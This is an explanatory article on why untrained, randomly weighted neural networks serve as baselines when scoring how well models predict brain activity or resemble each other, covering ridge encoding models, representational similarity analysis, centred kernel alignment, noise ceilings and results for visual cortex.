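# Untrained networks as a baseline for brain-prediction and representation-similarity scores

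## How models are compared with brains and with each other

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a long list of numbers at each layer. Since about 2014, neuroscientists have used these numbers to predict a person's brain activity as they look at the same photograph or read the same sentence. The accuracy of the prediction is the network's brain score. Many researchers treat a high score as evidence that the network and the brain represent the world in similar ways.

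A network gets its abilities from training, which adjusts millions or billions of internal weights. An untrained network, whose weights are still at their random starting values, cannot recognise objects or complete sentences, yet its brain score sometimes comes close to that of the trained network. In those cases, the score may reflect the network's architecture, a simple property of the stimuli that any network would preserve, or a side effect of the statistical method used to relate network activity to brain activity. The same doubt about what a score measures applies when researchers compare two AI systems.

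### What the scanner records and what the network supplies

Most of the brain data come from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). When neurons in a patch of tissue become more active, they use more energy, more oxygen-rich blood flows in, and the scanner detects the change in oxygenation. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* therefore calls the signal "an indirect measure of neuronal activity".

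The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, or three-dimensional pixels, and returns one number per voxel per scan. A voxel is usually several millimetres across, and Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that it can represent about a million brain cells. A whole-brain scan takes one to four seconds, according to the survey *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and the blood response peaks four or five seconds after the stimulus, according to *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery*. Each number is therefore a blurred sum over many cells and several seconds. Some laboratories record from electrodes on the brain's surface or magnetic sensors outside the head, which are much faster, and apply the same comparison methods.

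For the network, a researcher feeds in the same *n* stimuli, records the output of all *p* units in one layer, and stacks the results into a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *p* columns. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) sets up the comparison this way. A layer of an image network has outputs for every location in the picture, and researchers often average them over the whole picture or within each cell of a coarse grid. A language model produces one vector per token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the scanner may give one measurement per sentence. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) adds up the vectors of all tokens in a sentence, while earlier analyses of the same data used the vector of the last token. These choices affect which properties of the stimulus are preserved in *X*. For example, a sum over tokens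 can grow with the number of words.

### Encoding models

An encoding model is a regression that predicts each voxel's response from the network's activity. Let *y* be one voxel's responses to the training stimuli. The model predicts *Xw*, where *w* holds one weight per unit. Ordinary least squares would choose the weights with the smallest squared error, but a layer often has more units than there are stimuli, and then some set of weights can fit any responses perfectly, noise included. Ridge regression guards against this with a penalty on large weights. It minimises

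$$\lVert y - Xw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

and Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019), in *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, give the solution:

$$\hat{w} = (X^\top X + \lambda I)^{-1} X^\top y$$

Here *I* is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ = 0, the formula is ordinary least squares. As λ grows, the weights shrink towards zero and the predictions approach the voxel's average response. Analysts choose λ by cross-validation. They hold back part of the training data, fit the rest with many values of λ, and keep the value that best predicts the held-back part.

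When the stimulus is continuous, such as a film or a story, the regression must also account for the slow blood response. The tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) does this by including copies of every feature delayed by 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds, with a separate weight for each copy. This allows the shape of the response to differ from voxel to voxel. Each voxel has its own regression, so a typical scan of about 100,000 voxels requires about 100,000 regressions per person.

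The test uses stimuli that were not used for fitting. For example, *High-level visual representations in the human brain* used data from eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, a large public collection of fMRI responses to photographs. The study described each image by 768 numbers from a language model, chose among 20 penalty strengths by five-fold cross-validation, and tested on 515 images that all eight people had seen three times.

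Two measures of accuracy are common. One is the Pearson correlation *r* between predicted and measured responses across the test stimuli. The other is the out-of-sample *R*²:

$$R^2_{\text{oos}} = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}_{\text{model}}}{\text{MSE}_{\text{mean}}}$$

*The out-of-sample $R^2$* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) defines *R*² by comparing the fitted model's mean squared error (MSE) on held-out stimuli with that of a null model, which ignores the stimulus and always predicts the mean of the training data. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no improvement on the null model. An overfitted model can easily produce negative values. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions, whereas *R*² falls when they are too large or too small.

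Both measures also depend on how much data was used for the fit. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) gives explicit formulas showing that the expected *R*² differs between samples of different sizes from the same population, even though the underlying relation is the same. A fair comparison between a trained and an untrained network therefore uses the same stimuli, voxels and training split for both.

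Averaging over voxels gives one score per layer. Many studies report the best layer's score, as Feghhi and colleagues do. Others fix the layer in advance, as Leutenegger (2026) does in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (V1 is the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision). Choosing the best of 48 layers gives a network 48 chances to score well partly by luck, so a fair comparison also uses the best of the untrained network's 48 layers.

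For each voxel, the regression can use whichever units help and ignore the rest. A good score shows that the layer contains information that a linear readout can use to predict the voxel. It doesn't show whether the network itself uses that information, or whether the layer as a whole is organised like the brain region.

### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares the two systems' internal layouts without the regression. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens it to comparing the street plans of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, cities that differ enormously in size but may still have similar layouts.

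Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, set out the procedure. For every pair of stimuli *i* and *j*, the analyst computes how different the two activity patterns are, commonly as one minus their correlation:

$$D_{ij} = 1 - \operatorname{corr}(x_i, x_j)$$

where *x*ᵢ is row *i* of *X*. The result is 0 for patterns that correlate perfectly, 1 for uncorrelated patterns and 2 for opposite ones. The full table is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM). The same calculation on the voxel patterns gives a second table, *B*, and the RSA score is the rank correlation between the two, taken over each pair once:

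$$\text{RSA} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\left(D_{ij},\, B_{ij}\right), \quad i < j$$

Nili and colleagues recommend ranks because blood flow may distort the distances between neural patterns in a non-linear way, and the order of the distances is a safer thing to compare than their exact sizes. (If a model predicts many equal distances they prefer Kendall's τ_A, a rank correlation that treats ties more fairly.)

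With four pictures there are six pairs. The dissimilarities in this example are invented, with ranks in brackets:

| Pair | Network | Brain region |
|---|---|---|
| cat – dog | 0.4 (2) | 0.5 (1) |
| car – truck | 0.3 (1) | 0.6 (2) |
| cat – truck | 0.8 (4) | 0.9 (3) |
| dog – car | 0.7 (3) | 1.0 (4) |
| cat – car | 0.9 (5) | 1.1 (5) |
| dog – truck | 1.0 (6) | 1.2 (6) |

The ranks differ by one place in four rows and agree in two, so the squared differences add up to 4. Spearman's formula for six pairs gives 1 − (6 × 4)/(6 × 35), or about 0.89. In both systems, the animals are close together, the vehicles are close together, and the two groups are far apart. This comparison doesn't require matching units to voxels, so it works even if the layer has a thousand units and the brain region has three hundred voxels.

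Standard RSA computes distances from all units without reweighting them, whereas an encoding model can give useless units a weight near zero. The two methods can therefore rank the same pair of networks differently.

### Centred kernel alignment

For comparisons between artificial networks, one of the most widely used scores is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. Let *X* and *Y* hold two networks' activity for the same stimuli, after the analyst has subtracted each unit's mean. Linear CKA is

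$$\text{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}$$

‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The numerator sums the squared covariances between every unit of one network and every unit of the other, apart from a constant that cancels, and the denominator scales the result to between 0 and 1. Comparing *XX*ᵀ and *YY*ᵀ, the two tables of similarities between stimuli, gives the same number, so CKA is closely related to RSA. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these tables.

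CKA stays the same if a network's units are reordered or rotated, or if all its activity is multiplied by one constant, but it changes if some directions of activity are stretched more than others. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They proved that if no invertible linear transformation can change an index, the index gives the same result for any full-rank representation with at least as many units as there are stimuli. Unpenalised regression has the same problem. The numerator of linear CKA is a sum of squares and cannot be negative, so two unrelated networks will almost always score above zero on a finite set of stimuli.

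### Reliability and the noise ceiling

A voxel's response to the same picture varies between viewings, and its reliability is the degree to which these repeated measurements agree. To estimate reliability, a researcher averages the responses within each half of the repetitions, correlates the two sets of averages, and corrects the result *r* to 2*r*/(1 + *r*), because each half contains only half the data. For the encoding models, Leutenegger measures reliability on pictures that the main analysis does not use and keeps only voxels with a corrected value above 0.2.

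The noise ceiling is an estimate of the best score any model could reach, given that noise. For a single voxel, *In silico discovery of representational relationships across visual cortex* computes it as a percentage of variance:

$$\text{NC} = 100 \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise, and *n* is the number of presentations that go into the average. If signal and noise are equally large, the ceiling is 50% for one presentation and 75% for three. Authors often divide a model's score by the ceiling, so that 15% of variance under a 30% ceiling becomes "half of what is explainable".

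For RSA, Nili and colleagues estimate the noise ceiling's upper bound by correlating each person's RDM with the group average, and its lower bound by leaving that person out of the average. Lage-Castellanos and colleagues caution that the usual ceiling for encoding models accounts for noise only in the test data and assumes unlimited training data, so even a correct model will tend to fall short of it in a real experiment. Noise can also hide differences between models, which makes ties harder to interpret.

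### Random weights and what training changes

A network's architecture specifies how many layers it has, which units connect to which, and what fixed operation each layer applies. The weights are the strengths of the connections. They start as random numbers, often drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and a number called the seed determines the particular draw. Training then runs examples through the network, measures its error on a task such as naming an object or predicting the next word, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated many times and changes the weights but not the architecture. When a trained and an untrained network have the same architecture and are given the same stimuli, any structure in the trained network's activity that is consistently absent from the untrained network's must have been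 learned.

An untrained network can be set up in more than one way. Many image networks contain normalisation layers that store running averages of activity. Leutenegger tests one untrained network with these averages at their default values and another with the averages set by running ordinary images through the network, without changing its weights. A related control is the re-randomised network, a trained network whose weights are replaced with random ones that have, for example, the same mean and variance. This preserves the overall size of the trained weights but destroys their arrangement. In either case, one random draw is a sample of one, so careful studies average over several seeds, and Feghhi and colleagues use ten.

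### Three reference points

A raw score of, say, 0.2 means little alone. Researchers can set it against three kinds of reference, and each answers a different question.

To test whether there is any relation at all, an analyst shuffles the pairing, so that the brain's response to one picture is matched with the network's activity for another, and recomputes the score many times. The resulting distribution is the permutation null. In the four-picture example, swapping the labels "dog" and "car" in the network's data alone changes the correlation from 0.89 to −0.94. Four pictures allow only 24 orderings, though, and Nili and colleagues ask for at least seven stimuli in principle and twenty in their software. Shuffling also shows the chance level, which is not always zero. For linear CKA it is above zero, and Leutenegger points out that a correlation computed over pooled cross-validation folds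 can be expected to fall below zero when the features carry no signal.

Passing this test shows only that a model explains some variance, which Nili and colleagues call "a very low bar for a computational account of a brain representation". They also warn against using the shuffle to compare two models, since it simulates a case where neither is related to the brain. A trained network may score far above the null and still score no higher than an untrained one.

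To test whether a network's score reflects more than simple properties such as brightness or sentence length, the analyst predicts the voxels from those properties alone. For pictures, Leutenegger uses luminance and local contrast, averaged over the cells of a grid. For short passages of text, Feghhi and colleagues use the number of words in a sentence and its position in the passage. If these features predict the voxels as well as the network does, the score is not evidence that the network and the brain share anything more complex. A joint regression measures how much the network adds. The network's unique variance is the *R*² of both feature sets together minus the *R*² of the simple features alone. If these are 0.20 and 0.15, the network adds 0.05. Joint fits often use banded ridge regression, which gives each feature set its own penalty, because a single penalty can give too little weight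 to one column of sentence lengths beside thousands of network units.

The untrained baseline is the score that an untrained or re-randomised network gets under exactly the same analysis. It helps test whether the relation between a model and a brain, or between two models, required learning. Random layers still pass on much of the information in their input, so this baseline can be well above the permutation null. Only the gap between the trained network's score and the baseline might reflect learned structure.

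Comparing a trained network with both an untrained network and simple features distinguishes cases that a single score would not. If the untrained network matches both the trained one and the simple features, the stimuli most likely explain both networks' scores. If it matches the trained network but clearly beats the simple features, the architecture may contribute to the score, or the list of simple features may be too short.

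### The claims at stake

Some researchers have argued from high brain scores that human language areas, like the language models that predict them, may be optimised to predict the next word. This argument holds only if the scores result from training. Others have taken good scores from untrained language models as a sign that the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, is itself biased towards brain-like computation. This argument fails if sentence length predicts brain activity equally well. Feghhi and colleagues dispute both arguments. Leutenegger sees a similar issue in vision, where the wiring plan alone may account for much of what the early visual areas represent, and learning for less, if random networks really do rival trained ones.

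In AI research, the claims are about the models themselves. Researchers may take a high CKA score as evidence that two separately trained models arrived at the same representation. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a network's internal activity stands for, similarly train sparse autoencoders and read the resulting units as concepts the model has learned. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites activations as a few active units out of many. Measurement noise is hardly a problem in this work, since researchers can record every unit and repeat the run at will, but architecture and inputs still influence the results. Two models that process the same sentences can both reflect sentence length, whatever else they learned, and a sparse autoencoder will also return units when its input comes from a network with random weights.

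## What a network carries before any training

An untrained network discards little of the information in its input. A wide layer with random weights responds similarly to two photographs with similar pixels and differently to two with different pixels. Brain activity also depends on the photograph, so a network that preserves information about the photograph has some chance of predicting that activity. The architecture and the regression can raise that chance considerably.

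### Random layers and the distances between inputs

The simplest case is a linear layer, in which each unit multiplies every input value by a random weight and adds up the results. For inputs *x* and *y*, one unit's outputs are *w*·*x* and *w*·*y*. If the weights are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of units, the product of these two outputs is *x*·*y*/*N* on average. A single unit may be far from this average, but the sum over all *N* units comes close to *x*·*y*, so the layer roughly preserves lengths and angles. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma gives the number of units required. Nachum, Hazła and colleagues (2021), in *A Johnson–Lindenstrauss Framework for Randomly Initialized CNNs*, state it for the cosine of the angle between two inputs. The cosine changes by less than ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

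$$N > \frac{c \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where *c* is a constant. Halving the permitted error takes four times as many units, however many pixels the input has.

Most networks follow the weighted sum with a non-linear step. A common one is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive values alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out how such a layer transforms angles when its weights are Gaussian (random draws from a bell curve centred on zero) and the number of units grows without limit. Two inputs at angle θ come out with cosine

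$$\cos\theta_{\text{out}} = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Cho and Saul also apply the formula repeatedly to imitate a network with many layers. For three angles it gives:

| Angle between inputs | Cosine of inputs | After 1 layer | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 0.866 | 0.881 | 0.947 |
| 60° | 0.500 | 0.609 | 0.898 |
| 90° | 0.000 | 0.318 | 0.872 |

The 90° case shows why the cosines rise. A unit's weighted sums for two perpendicular inputs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, so their products cancel on average across units. After ReLU, no output is negative, so the products no longer cancel. A standard normal variable has a mean of 0.399 and a mean square of 0.5 after ReLU, so the cosine is 0.399²/0.5, or 0.318.

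All the cosines rise, but their order stays the same. The slope of the formula is −(π − θ) sin θ/π, which is negative for every angle between 0° and 180°, so a larger input angle always gives a lower output cosine. In the wide limit, rank-based RSA with cosine distance therefore gives this layer exactly the same score as the raw input. Suppose the network column in the earlier four-picture example held cosine distances between the raw pictures. A wide random ReLU layer would change the distances 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 to about 0.25, 0.32, 0.52, 0.58, 0.63 and 0.68. The ranks would stay the same, so the correlation with the brain region would still be 0.89.

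Correlation distance also subtracts each pattern's mean over units. The layer's correlations for the three angles are then 0.825, 0.426 and 0, again in the same order as the input cosines. Applying correlation distance to the raw pixels may give a slightly different ranking, because it subtracts each image's mean pixel value.

### Stacking random layers

In the wide limit, the pairs keep their order of similarity through any number of layers, but the differences shrink. After ten layers, the cosines of the 30° and 90° pairs differ by less than 0.08, and after a hundred layers all three cosines are above 0.99. In theory this shrinkage doesn't affect ranks, but in a real network random fluctuations can be larger than the remaining differences and change the order of the pairs.

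Jakub and Nica (2023), in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, calculated these fluctuations for ReLU networks of finite width. In an infinitely wide network, the angle between two inputs shrinks in proportion to one over the depth. With *n* units per layer, it eventually shrinks exponentially, and each layer also adds a variance of about 8/*n* to the logarithm of sin²θ. After 30 layers of 256 units, the standard deviation of that logarithm is about 0.97, so the angle in one random network can easily be 1.6 times larger or smaller than is typical. In 5,000 simulations of such networks, the angles at layer 30 matched the predicted distribution.

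These results assume a particular scale for the random weights, which theorists call the edge of chaos. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) reports that with smaller weights, the correlation between any two inputs approaches 1 exponentially fast. With larger weights, it settles at some value below 1. For networks that use tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, *On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that this final value does not depend on how similar the inputs were. A deep network of that kind therefore erases the layout of its inputs. Width also matters. According to *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (2026), a tanh network only 64 units wide, with weights at the theoretical edge, still shrinks the distance between two inputs 14-fold over a hundred layers.

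Practical networks have components that change this behaviour, chiefly normalisation layers and skip connections. A normalisation layer that subtracts each unit's mean removes the overlap that ReLU creates. *On the Learnability of Deep Random Networks* (2019) shows that random ReLU layers with this step move the angles between inputs towards 90 degrees. One such layer lowers cosines of 0.866 and 0.5 to 0.825 and 0.426, the same values that correlation distance gave, and further layers lower them again. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so part of the original signal reaches the deeper layers directly. Transformers have skip connections around every block, which is one reason the input tokens can still be read from the last layer of a random transformer.

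### What convolution and pooling contribute

The layers described so far connect every unit to every input value. A convolutional layer instead applies small filters, perhaps 3 pixels by 3, at every position in the image, and each filter produces one map of outputs. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern is worth detecting wherever it occurs. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes these properties, along with the hierarchy of layers, as hardcoded knowledge about the spatial structure of natural images. Architectural bias is the general term for what an architecture favours regardless of its weights.

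A random convolutional layer largely preserves the similarity between photographs. Nachum and colleagues sampled 200 pairs of images from each of three standard collections, including ImageNet, and passed them through one random layer with 100 filters and ReLU. The cosine similarity between the two images in a pair was nearly the same after the layer as before it, without the rise that Cho and Saul's formula predicts. The formula held for pairs of correlated random-noise images. Nachum and colleagues attribute the difference to the large, nearly uniform patches in natural images. Inside two uniform patches, the pieces of image under the filter are multiples of each other, and ReLU does not change the angle between parallel inputs. They proved this for a simple model of black-and-white images with large patches. The result is for a single layer, but early visual cortex is usually compared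 with the first few layers, where random-weight networks do best.

Convolution also helps a regression predict the response of a V1 voxel, which depends mainly on one small region of the visual field. A convolutional map has outputs for every region, so the regression can put its weight on those for the voxel's region. These outputs can be useful even if the filters are not good edge detectors. If a patch of image doubles in intensity, the output of any ReLU filter without an added constant either doubles or stays at zero, so the average over many random filters tracks the strength of the signal in each region, which depends on local brightness and contrast.

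Pooling layers then average the outputs in a small neighbourhood, or keep only the largest. If an edge moves by one pixel, a filter's response to it also moves by one pixel, and the average over a block of 4 by 4 positions stays the same as long as the response remains inside the block. This holds for both random and trained filters. *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) included a two-stage network of random filters and attributed its tolerance to small shifts to this averaging. Repeating the filtering and pooling extends the tolerance to larger shifts. *Unraveling the complexity of rat object vision requires a full convolutional network* tested an untrained VGG-16, a convolutional network with 16 weight layers, on shifted, resized and rotated objects. Its pattern of correct and incorrect discriminations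 came closer to that of rats from layer to layer.

In *Spatial filters in neural network models of visual cortex*, Passi, Kazemian and Bonner (2024) fixed all of a network's spatial filters as wavelets, a standard mathematical set, and trained only the weights that mix the filters' outputs. The model rivalled a fully pretrained network at predicting visual cortex activity. This suggests that training matters less for the filters than for how a network combines them, although a designed wavelet is a better starting point than a random filter.

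An architecture can also contain information that someone obtained from brain data. In *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, Kuhn et al. used an evolutionary search to find convolutional architectures that align well with the brain when their weights are random. These untrained networks scored higher than pretrained image classifiers under both regression and RSA, but the search had chosen their architectures by comparing many candidates with brain recordings. Standard architectures have gone through a milder selection, since engineers kept the designs that worked on photographs. A good untrained score can therefore reflect people's selection of the architecture as well as chance in the random weights.

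### Width and the fitted readout

In an encoding model, the network's weights stay fixed and only the regression is fitted to the brain data. A regression on a random layer can still predict responses that a linear regression on the raw input cannot. Suppose a voxel responds to the size of a contrast signal *x* but not to its sign, so its response is |*x*|. If positive and negative values are equally common, the best linear prediction from *x* is a constant. Take two random ReLU units with weights 1.3 and −0.7. The first outputs 1.3*x* when *x* is positive, the second outputs 0.7|*x*| when *x* is negative, and each is zero otherwise. A regression that multiplies the first output by 0.77 and the second by 1.43, then adds them, recovers |*x*| almost exactly.

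More units give the regression more features to draw on. *To go deep or wide in learning?* (2014) describes the same arrangement for classification, in which random hidden units feed a fitted linear classifier, and reports that performance improves as the number of units grows. In a large enough population, some units will respond selectively to a category by chance. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* follows an earlier study by the same researchers that found selectivity for faces in a randomly initialised network. A regression can give such units large weights even if they are rare. Some very wide untrained convolutional networks predict visual cortex well when a regression is fitted to their units.

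In an infinitely wide network, the particular random weights no longer matter. Ridge regression on a layer depends only on the inner products between the activity patterns for different stimuli, and Cho and Saul's formula gives those inner products directly. Cho and Saul used it to build classifiers that behave like an infinitely wide random network with a trained readout, and tested them on two sets of small greyscale images designed to favour deep networks. The first task, with 12,000 training images, was to classify rectangles by whether they were wider than they were tall. Error ranged from 22.36% to 25.64%, depending on the version of the formula and the number of layers, against 22.50% for a deep belief network, one of the leading trained deep models at the time. The second task, with 8,000 training images, was to classify white regions by whether they were convex, and errors ranged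 from 17.15% to 20.51%, against 18.63%. On both tasks the best random-feature classifier beat the trained network and the worst did not, but both tasks were far simpler than recognising objects in photographs.

The readout has limits, and they indicate what training could add. For each main direction of variation in the layer's activity, let *s*² be the sum of squared activity along it over the training stimuli. Ridge regression keeps a fraction

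$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \lambda}$$

of the weight that ordinary least squares would give that direction. With λ = 10, a strong direction with *s*² = 100 keeps 91% of its weight, and a faint one with *s*² = 1 keeps 9%. A random layer may contain the information that separates animals from vehicles, but only in faint directions that the penalty suppresses. Training can make the same information prominent, so a regression can find it with a few hundred stimuli. More stimuli increase *s*² in every direction, which gives the faint ones a better chance. The gap between a trained and an untrained network can thus depend on the size of the brain dataset as well as on the networks.

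A flexible readout can also hide differences between trained models. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* compared 224 models and found that many predicted brain activity about equally well even though their internal representations clearly differed. The paper suggests that the standard methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible. Standard RSA has no fitted weights, so it lacks this flexibility. If an untrained network does well under regression but badly under RSA, much of its regression score probably comes from the readout.

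### Choosing the random weights

Researchers call several kinds of network "untrained." *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) uses four of the five controls below, all except shuffling, to test sparse autoencoders. The experiments used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published the weights from before the first training step.

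| Control | Keeps | Removes |
|---|---|---|
| Original starting weights | Architecture; starting distribution of the weights | Every change that training made, including changes in scale |
| Gaussian weights matched to the trained mean and variance | Architecture; trained scale of each weight matrix | Arrangement of the weights; extreme values |
| Shuffled trained weights | Architecture; exact set of trained values | Which value connects which units |
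| Matched Gaussian weights with trained embeddings | Architecture; trained scale; learned word vectors | Learned arrangement in all later layers |
| Trained weights with random noise as input | Learned weights after the embeddings | Identity of the input words |

Comparing a trained network with its own starting weights is the cleanest test of what training did as a whole. If nobody saved those weights, new ones drawn with the same initialization method work as well. But training often changes the size of the weights, and so the size of the activity in each layer. A score that is sensitive to scale may then differ between the trained and untrained networks for that reason alone.

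Matching the trained mean and variance deals with this problem, but a re-randomised network then still contains a little of what the original learned, because the scale of each layer is itself a result of training. That scale helps determine whether random layers pull inputs together or push them apart. Re-randomising also changes the balance of strong and weak directions in the weights. Trained weight matrices tend to have a few strong directions and many weak ones, whereas independent Gaussian draws spread their strength more evenly. *Investigating power laws in neural network models of visual cortex* describes a method for initialising convolutional networks with a chosen balance, and this choice significantly changed the corresponding balance in the networks' activity. A control that also matched the balance in the trained weights would be stricter than one that matched only the variance.

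Shuffling keeps every trained value but moves it to a random place. A filter for vertical edges shows how this differs from a Gaussian redraw. Each of its three rows is −1, 0, 1, so its weights sum to zero and it doesn't respond to a uniform patch. Shuffling within the filter destroys its preference for vertical edges but keeps the zero sum. A Gaussian redraw with the same mean and variance typically has a sum about 2.4 away from zero, so the new filter also responds to plain brightness. Shuffling across the whole layer removes the individual filters' zero sums too. The difference between the two methods is often smaller in wide, fully connected layers, because a sum of many random terms is close to Gaussian even if the terms aren't. However, shuffling keeps any very large weights, and a few of these can break that approximation.

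For language models, researchers must also decide whether to randomize the embeddings, the vectors that a model assigns to tokens before the first layer. Training gives related words similar embeddings, and random layers roughly preserve the distances between their inputs. A network with trained embeddings and random weights everywhere else therefore passes learned word similarities up through its layers, so calling it untrained is misleading. If the embeddings are random too, "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "truck". The network still gives the same vector to every occurrence of "cat", and its activity can still reflect sentence length and word position, which matter a great deal for untrained GPT-2. The noise control of Heap and colleagues removes word identity by drawing a new random vector each time a token occurs. It keeps the trained layers, so it tests how much a score depends on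 consistent input but doesn't test the effect of training.

### Normalisation, seeds and layers

The normalisation layers in image networks usually perform batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activity *z* using a stored mean μ and variance σ²:

$$z' = \gamma \, \frac{z - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Training sets γ and β and accumulates μ and σ² from the training images, while ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In a new network, μ and β are 0, and σ² and γ are 1. As *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) notes, the layer then has almost no effect when the network is evaluated, whereas the trained network's layers are fully active. Comparing trained and untrained networks at these default settings therefore changes both the weights and the effect of the normalisation.

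Leutenegger also tests a calibrated version, in which μ and σ² come from 50 batches of small photographs from the CIFAR collection. This version subtracts each unit's average, which removes the shared overlap that ReLU creates and so changes the distances between stimuli. It also uses some statistics of natural images, so it is no longer free of data. Neither version is correct in general, and a careful study reports both. Networks with layer normalisation, including most transformers, avoid this choice because they compute the mean and variance separately for each input.

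Other details of the architecture can matter just as much. Truzzi and Cusack (2020), in *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of Visual Activity in the Brain*, used RSA to compare two versions of the image network AlexNet with human inferior temporal cortex, a region involved in object recognition. One was the standard version, and the other had batch normalisation and a hand-designed edge filter before the first layer. Training improved the match to the brain in the standard version but worsened it in the modified one, so an untrained baseline from one version would be a poor control for the other.

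A study measures the baseline more precisely when it uses more random seeds. *Inductive biases, pretraining and fine-tuning jointly account for brain responses to speech* (Millet and King, 2021) used six seeds for the untrained network and six for each kind of trained network, then averaged the brain scores. Leutenegger used five seeds for small networks and three for larger untrained ones. Narrow and deep networks need more seeds because the distances between inputs vary more from seed to seed. Studies should average the scores, not combine the networks' activity. Combining the activity of six random networks into one set of features would create a network six times as wide and give the regression more features to choose from.

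Picking the best-scoring layer can inflate a network's score by chance. If 12 layers were equally good and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, the highest score would be about 0.016 above the true value on average. The real bias is usually smaller because neighbouring layers have similar errors, and choosing the layer on separate stimuli avoids it. Trained and untrained networks may also peak at different depths, so using the trained network's best layer for both can put the untrained one at a disadvantage, especially when its random layers have already made the representations of different inputs more alike by that depth. Millet and King avoid picking a layer by giving the regression the sound features and all layers up to a certain depth, then measuring how much the score rises with each layer they add.

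A trained network can beat one of these controls and only tie with another. For example, a language model might beat its original starting weights but tie with a copy that has random weights of the trained size. The learned scale could then account for the whole advantage. Another model might beat a fully random copy but tie with one that keeps the trained embeddings, which would suggest that its advantage comes from the word vectors. The choice of control can also affect how results are plotted. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) compares models of visual cortex and starts the vertical axis of each plot at the average score of a random-weight network with the same architecture, so the plots show only each model's gain over that score. Sampling the random weights differently could move the starting point and make every model's gain look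 larger or smaller.

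## Image models and visual cortex

Visual signals enter the cortex at V1 and pass through V2 and V4 to inferior temporal cortex (IT). A V1 cell responds to edges and contrast in one small part of the visual field. Many IT cells respond to whole objects, such as faces, and keep responding when the object moves or changes size. Random convolutional filters preserve local contrast, so an untrained network has a good chance of predicting V1 responses. IT should be harder to predict, because two photographs of dogs can have very different pixels and nothing in a random filter groups them together.

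Experiments since 2016 have partly confirmed this expectation, but some untrained networks have scored nearly as high as trained ones in IT too, or higher. Most of the trained networks in these experiments learned to classify ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories.

### Early results

*Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics* (2016) compared a network trained on object recognition with an untrained one. The untrained network predicted V1 better but did worse in IT and in a region of parietal cortex. The study also tested two networks trained with random labels, one on photographs and the other on smoothed noise. Neither could learn real object categories, but both still predicted V1 and IT, although not the parietal region. Some of a network's IT score therefore doesn't depend on having learned object categories.

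Results for other areas and species were mixed. *Correspondence of Deep Neural Networks and the Brain for Visual Textures* (2018) gave the first two layers of a network random weights between −1 and 1 and averaged over ten draws. The second layer fitted V2 responses to textures less well with these weights than with learned ones. In mice, *How well do deep neural networks trained on object recognition* found that random weights predicted four visual areas as well as trained ones. The study suggests that mouse vision may serve behaviours other than recognising objects in still pictures, which would make ImageNet the wrong training for a model of mouse vision.

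Truzzi and Cusack then compared seven layers of a modified AlexNet with random weights to those of the standard trained AlexNet, using representational similarity analysis with 92 images and fMRI data from 15 adults. The untrained network matched human inferior temporal cortex significantly better in four layers, and the other three showed no significant difference. But the networks differed in architecture as well as weights, because the modified one had a hand-designed edge filter that removes colour and increases local contrast. Truzzi and Cusack doubt that the filter explains the result, since earlier work had found that an edge detector alone did much worse than AlexNet.

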